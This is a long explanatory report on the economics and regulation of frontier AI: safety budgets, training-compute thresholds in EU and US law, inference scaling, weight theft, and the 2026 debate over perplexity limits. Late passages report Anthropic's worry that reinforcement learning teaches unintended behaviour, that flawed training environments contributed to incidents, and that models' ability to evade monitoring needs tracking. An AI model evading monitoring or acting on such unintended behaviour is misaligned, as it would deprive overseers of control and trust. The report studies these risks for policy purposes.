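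The effect on margins depends on the safety measure. The earlier figures imply that Anthropic spent about 18 cents or less on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Monitoring that added 1% to this would cost less than a fifth of a cent, and even the original 23.7% overhead would cost at most about four cents. Competition gives developers a reason to make monitoring cheaper, which they have done, but at 1% they would save little by dropping it.

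Delay is a bigger problem, because a developer that pauses alone loses part of the period in which it can charge most. If the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter, it drops about 15% in two weeks. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks laboratories may need to slow down. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI paused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

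But safety work can also earn money. After InstructGPT's post-training, human judges preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Businesses want agents that don't leak data or invent facts, and a model that wrongly refuses fewer requests is a better product. OpenAI decided not to charge customers for its new monitoring, which suggests it saw some commercial value in restoring trust after the breach, or at least a risk in charging.

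This argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. Customers gain little from tests for rare catastrophes that would mostly harm other people, so companies under competitive pressure are most likely to cut those tests. Company law can still allow directors to pay for them. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but this duty doesn't set a minimum safety budget.

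Lack of money isn't always the obstacle to more safety work, either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If safety took 6% of roughly $6 billion in R&D compute over that period, doubling it would have cost about $360 million, less than a tenth of the company's cash flow. But chips are scarcer than cash, and the Superalignment team complained that it couldn't get them.

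There seems to be no published estimate of how much revenue a developer earns because customers trust its safety work, or how much it loses because that work causes delays. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether safety spending pays for itself overall.

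## Using training compute as a point of control

The European Union, California and New York all use the number of operations used to train a model to decide which developers must test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents. The count is a practical way to find large developers before they release anything, but it is a poorer guide to what a finished model can do, and it does not limit how many copies people run.

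### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as a point of control. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss tends to make the model more capable. Greater capability makes misuse more dangerous and leads people to rely on the model more. These relationships are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

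Supporters of using training compute as a point of control defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's size and the number of training tokens, so a regulator can ask for strong security during the run. Tests of ability can't be done until there is a model to test. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Limits on compute are also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

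Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high enough threshold spares universities and small companies. This argument has weakened for the lower thresholds. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $139 million. Heim and Koessler estimate half as much, using a rental price they call rather optimistic. Either way, 10²⁵ FLOP now costs about a thousandth of what a frontier developer spends on R&D compute in a year. Apertus, the Swiss public model, would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP with another 9 trillion training tokens.

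Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to be only an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses one should have to notify the regulator and study the model's risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. EU law already treats large websites this way, since a platform has to assess its risks once it reaches 45 million monthly users.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

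The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

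These duties began in August 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, and models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

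The United States had no federal law of this kind when New York finished its own in March 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, as Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a heavily amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk explains that the act places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must publish a plan for managing risks and follow it. IRMI quotes a definition that counts "integer or floating-point operations", so training with integer arithmetic doesn't exempt a developer.

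| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Every provider of such a model | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |

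### Testing a model against the EU line

Pretraining the worked model takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold and far below the American one. But the EU total also includes compute for fine-tuning, generating synthetic data, and other work that improves a model before release, according to a recital of the Act that Heim and Koessler quote.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | EU line |
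| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked model, pretraining only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a tenth as many operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Plus writing a trillion tokens of training data with a model of the same size | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 80-billion-parameter variant, pretraining only | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 300 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Below |

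The worked model is so close to the threshold that the counting conventions can affect whether it crosses. Training on some very long texts would bring its total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and full recomputation would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ if the developer had to count repeated work.

The 80-billion-parameter variant has the same loss as the worked model, but its pretraining alone crosses the compute threshold because its developer used more training compute to make it cheaper to serve. The model in the last row stays below the threshold, even though the corrected scaling formula gives it a slightly better loss than the other two (1.912 versus 1.921). It would cost more to serve, since each token takes nearly four times as many operations as in the 80-billion-parameter model.

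Few developers would choose a model's size just to avoid the EU's duties, because serving a popular product costs far more than complying with them. But for a product with little use, the larger model is cheaper to build and exempt from those duties.

### What the count leaves out

#### Later training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% except for one small robotics model, so it hardly affected the total. They also thought recounting after every small change would be impractical.

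The first reason no longer holds for every model. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. The EU's broader count suits such a model better, but it still treats all operations as equally useful. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training add different amounts of capability for the same compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

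The test for modified models allows a lot of further training. A company could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the model in the worked example before reaching a third of the original compute. That is about eight times the compute used for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning. The allowance grows with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for a whole new model.

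#### Distillation and better methods

Training the 20-billion-parameter student described earlier takes about a fifth of the compute at the EU threshold, regardless of how much was used to train its teacher. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of that law had a separate rule for distillation, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The compute for a student like this one costs $3.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, but $5.6 million at the November price of $2.95. Whether the rule covered the model would therefore have depended on when the developer rented its chips.

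Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, which is a much less certain estimate, the same drop would take ten months.

Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress that a regulator can respond to by lowering the threshold. But other changes could justify raising it, because falling chip prices bring smaller organisations within the rules, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless. They don't think it is obvious which way a threshold should move over time.

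### Ord's argument about inference

A count of training operations is a good measure of a model's ability only if that ability comes mostly from training. Ord argues that training compute and ability become less closely linked when developers raise performance by running a model for longer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. It would be exempt from all three laws, even though they all cover models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

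The example is at the optimistic end of the evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson expected such a large exchange only where software can easily check the answers, and even then only with at least ten times as much inference as Ord assumes. But some dangerous tasks are easy to check. For example, an agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded.

Cost also limits how widely anyone can use this method. An exchange with the worked model costs about a tenth of a cent, so using 10,000 times the inference would raise that to about $10. Someone who needs ten answers could easily afford this, but a service with a billion exchanges a day would pay $10 billion a day. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from people who use a very large multiple of the usual inference on a few important tasks.

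#### Replies to the argument

Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the thresholds. Extra inference also stops helping at some point, and raising that limit takes research. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise argues for repairing the thresholds rather than abandoning them, because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

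Another reply concerns Ord's view of pretraining. Ord wrote in October 2025, after reports that much larger models had brought only modest gains. Caputo argued from similar evidence in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that the new laws relied on a fading method. OpenAI's figures fit Ord's view until the end of 2025. Mowshowitz reads them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) as showing that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

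Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but can't exclude. The acceleration is evidence against the view that progress from pretraining had ended. It strengthens the case for compute thresholds less than one might expect, because loss can fall through better methods as well as through more operations.

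Ord proposes that evaluators test models with realistic inference budgets, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take into account. A law could also set two thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP for any model and perhaps 10²⁴ for models trained to use a lot of inference. Ord concedes that this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main attraction.

#### Inference used inside the laboratory

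A developer can also use the extra inference during training. The developer runs a model for longer to get better answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, it used thousands of calls to its network to search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

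Go has a clear winner, and Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with a similar process for language models. The process might stall after a few rounds. If it worked, the inference would count towards the EU's total because it is part of training. But Ord points out that the threshold leads to oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing. According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider must notify the Commission while it is still developing a model with systemic risk. This may warn the Commission earlier, but the public would still not find out.

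### How many copies the training cluster can run

Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. If the cluster has *n* chips with a peak speed of *F*, and training takes *t* seconds at utilisation *u*_training, then

$$n \times F \times u_{\text{training}} \times t = 6PD$$

A copy that writes *r* tokens per second needs 2*Pr* operations per second, so the cluster can run

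$$\text{copies} = \frac{n \times F \times u_{\text{serving}}}{2Pr} = \frac{u_{\text{serving}}}{u_{\text{training}}} \times \frac{3D}{t \times r}$$

Model size cancels out because a larger model needs more operations for each token but also needed a proportionally larger cluster to finish training in the same time.

For the worked model, 3*D* is 45 trillion tokens. If training took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, then with utilisation of 10% in serving and 40% in training,

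$$\frac{0.1}{0.4} \times \frac{4.5 \times 10^{13}}{7.8 \times 10^{6} \times 50} \approx 29{,}000$$

A "copy" here is one stream of text. The cluster has about 2,900 H100s, and each group of eight holds one set of weights and generates 80 streams at once. Together, the groups would generate about 125 billion tokens a day.

The result depends heavily on serving utilisation. At 20% utilisation the cluster could run 58,000 copies, but at the 0.5% that SemiAnalysis measured for fast replies on H100s, it could run only about 1,400. Long tasks also reduce the number. If each conversation has 140,000 tokens of history and the cache is compact, eight H100s can hold only 44 conversations, each generating about 42 tokens per second. The cluster could then run about 16,000 agents. Ignoring time spent reading and waiting for tools, these agents could finish about 2 million of the 50-call tasks described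 earlier each day.

Frontier developers have far more chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. A rough calculation supports that scale. At these rates, one H100 could run one copy of a model with ten times the worked model's parameters, so all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could run about 1.7 million copies.

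Whoever controls the cluster could therefore put a new model to work on a very large scale within days of finishing it, whether to answer customers or to do AI research inside the company. Ord argues that inference scaling would lessen this sudden effect. If each task needs 100 times more inference to reach the same quality, the cluster for the model in the worked example can do only as much work as 290 copies could without the extra inference, and the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Governments and safety researchers would then have some time to study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely.

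The number of copies the developer can run also rises after training, without any new training run for a regulator to count. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though it expects growth to slow. If the developer's capacity grew as fast, the developer could run 133,000 copies of the same model a year later.

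### Theft and open release

The example model's weights take up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 27 minutes. A thief would avoid the whole cost of developing the model but would still have to pay to run it. The value of the theft therefore depends on how much the thief wants to use the model.

| Use of stolen weights, at $2.95 per chip-hour | Chips | Cost |
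| --- | --- | --- |
| 29,000 copies for a year | 2,900 H100s | $75 million |
| 80 copies for a day | 8 H100s | $570 |

A rival company that wanted the model for the first kind of use would save $18 million on pretraining, which is less than three months of its running costs. Ord similarly argues that if inference grew a hundredfold, free weights would save only a small part of the total cost. The rival would save more if it would otherwise have had to repeat the research behind the model, which might have cost ten times as much as the training run.

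The smaller user could generate about 350 million tokens in a day for $570, enough for 350 attempts of a million tokens each at one hard problem. Ord warns that inference scaling makes misuse easier for someone who needs only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, because more models become good enough to provide them. A model weaker than the best may then be worth stealing.

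Once a model's weights are openly released, any company can legally host the model, and anyone can legally and cheaply train it to behave differently. The developer can monitor only the copies it runs itself, and it can't recall the weights if it later discovers a dangerous ability. It therefore has to test the model before release, using enough inference to reveal what determined users could get from it. Ord expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less overall if good performance needs a lot of inference, because their users would have to pay for that inference.

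#### Can regulators control the chips instead?

Running a stolen or open model at large scale still takes thousands of chips, which most people would have to rent. A government could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, and export controls can limit how many chips a country has. China's chip shortage shows that such limits can restrict how widely developers run their models, even when they can train good ones.

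This is a sound reply to fears about a thief suddenly running millions of copies, but it is weaker against smaller operations. Serving a model doesn't need the fast connections between chips that training does, so the 29,000 copies could run in 360 separate groups of eight H100s in different places. Customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls would not reliably stop someone who needs only eight chips, and Ord expects all three to become less effective as more of the work moves to inference.

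### Thresholds on other quantities

#### Capability

A capability threshold is closer to what regulators care about than a compute threshold, and it would cover gains from distillation, better methods and extra inference. But capability tests are expensive, can understate a model's ability when they use too little inference compute, and can be run only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and capability to decide what safeguards those models need. Ord says the EU could base its requirements on capability under the current AI Act, because the Commission can designate which models are covered, but California would have to change its law.

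#### Spending and revenue

New York's first version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The final version uses revenue above $500 million instead. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. But a well-funded start-up could spend heavily for years before earning that much. For example, Reflection AI has agreed to pay $1.8 billion a year for chips. If a start-up below the revenue threshold used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, it would still be a "frontier developer", but with lighter duties than a large developer.

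Total R&D compute spending would be a better measure of how serious a developer is, since final training runs may take only a tenth of it. This measure would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. Ord suggests that the loss of transparency about such models may strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of individual models. Because companies currently separate R&D from serving in different ways, a regulator would need rules for doing so.

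#### Inference

Whether a model exceeded a limit on total inference compute would depend mostly on how much people used it. With the same weights, the worked model uses 7 × 10²³ FLOP for serving over its life in the low-use forecast and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the high-use forecast. Nobody knows this total before release, and no single company knows it for an open model.

Heim and Koessler suggest considering the number of users alongside training compute to identify the most widely used models. They also mention that Biden's executive order required reports on large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. A threshold based on cluster size would cover inference as well as training, but it would miss small groups of chips.

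### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting AI development by a model's loss instead of its compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way to express the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The worked model's loss of 1.921 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.8. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then move to the next limit.

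OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its internal code that the models had not trained on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards before each step.

A limit on perplexity avoids some of the problems with counting operations. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can reach the limit without using more compute. The worked model and its 80-billion-parameter variant have the same loss, so they would be on the same side of any such limit. A limit at a loss of 1.915 would allow both and stop the slightly better 300-billion-parameter model, which is below the EU's compute threshold.

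#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study behind the 6*ND* rule, publishes the company's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

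Developers could also make a model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too, and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would easily notice this, but a developer could make subtler changes to its training data or to how its software divides text into tokens.

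Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

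#### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

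Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit would stop them from using. Progress could catch up quickly if someone stole those methods or if the limit ended. They still favour the proposal because it would buy time and developers could add other limits later.

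Pachocki's proposal would use a perplexity limit to halt models, while the compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law mainly oblige developers to test, plan and report. A misplaced compute threshold therefore causes some unnecessary work or leaves a regulator uninformed, but a misplaced perplexity limit could halt the wrong model. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. By that principle, perplexity would be more suitable for disclosure than as the sole basis for deciding when to stop. Comparing companies would also require a shared set of test text and a way to correct for the different tokens their models use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could set this up fairly easily, but their support is conditional on a reasonable third party judging the results, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.
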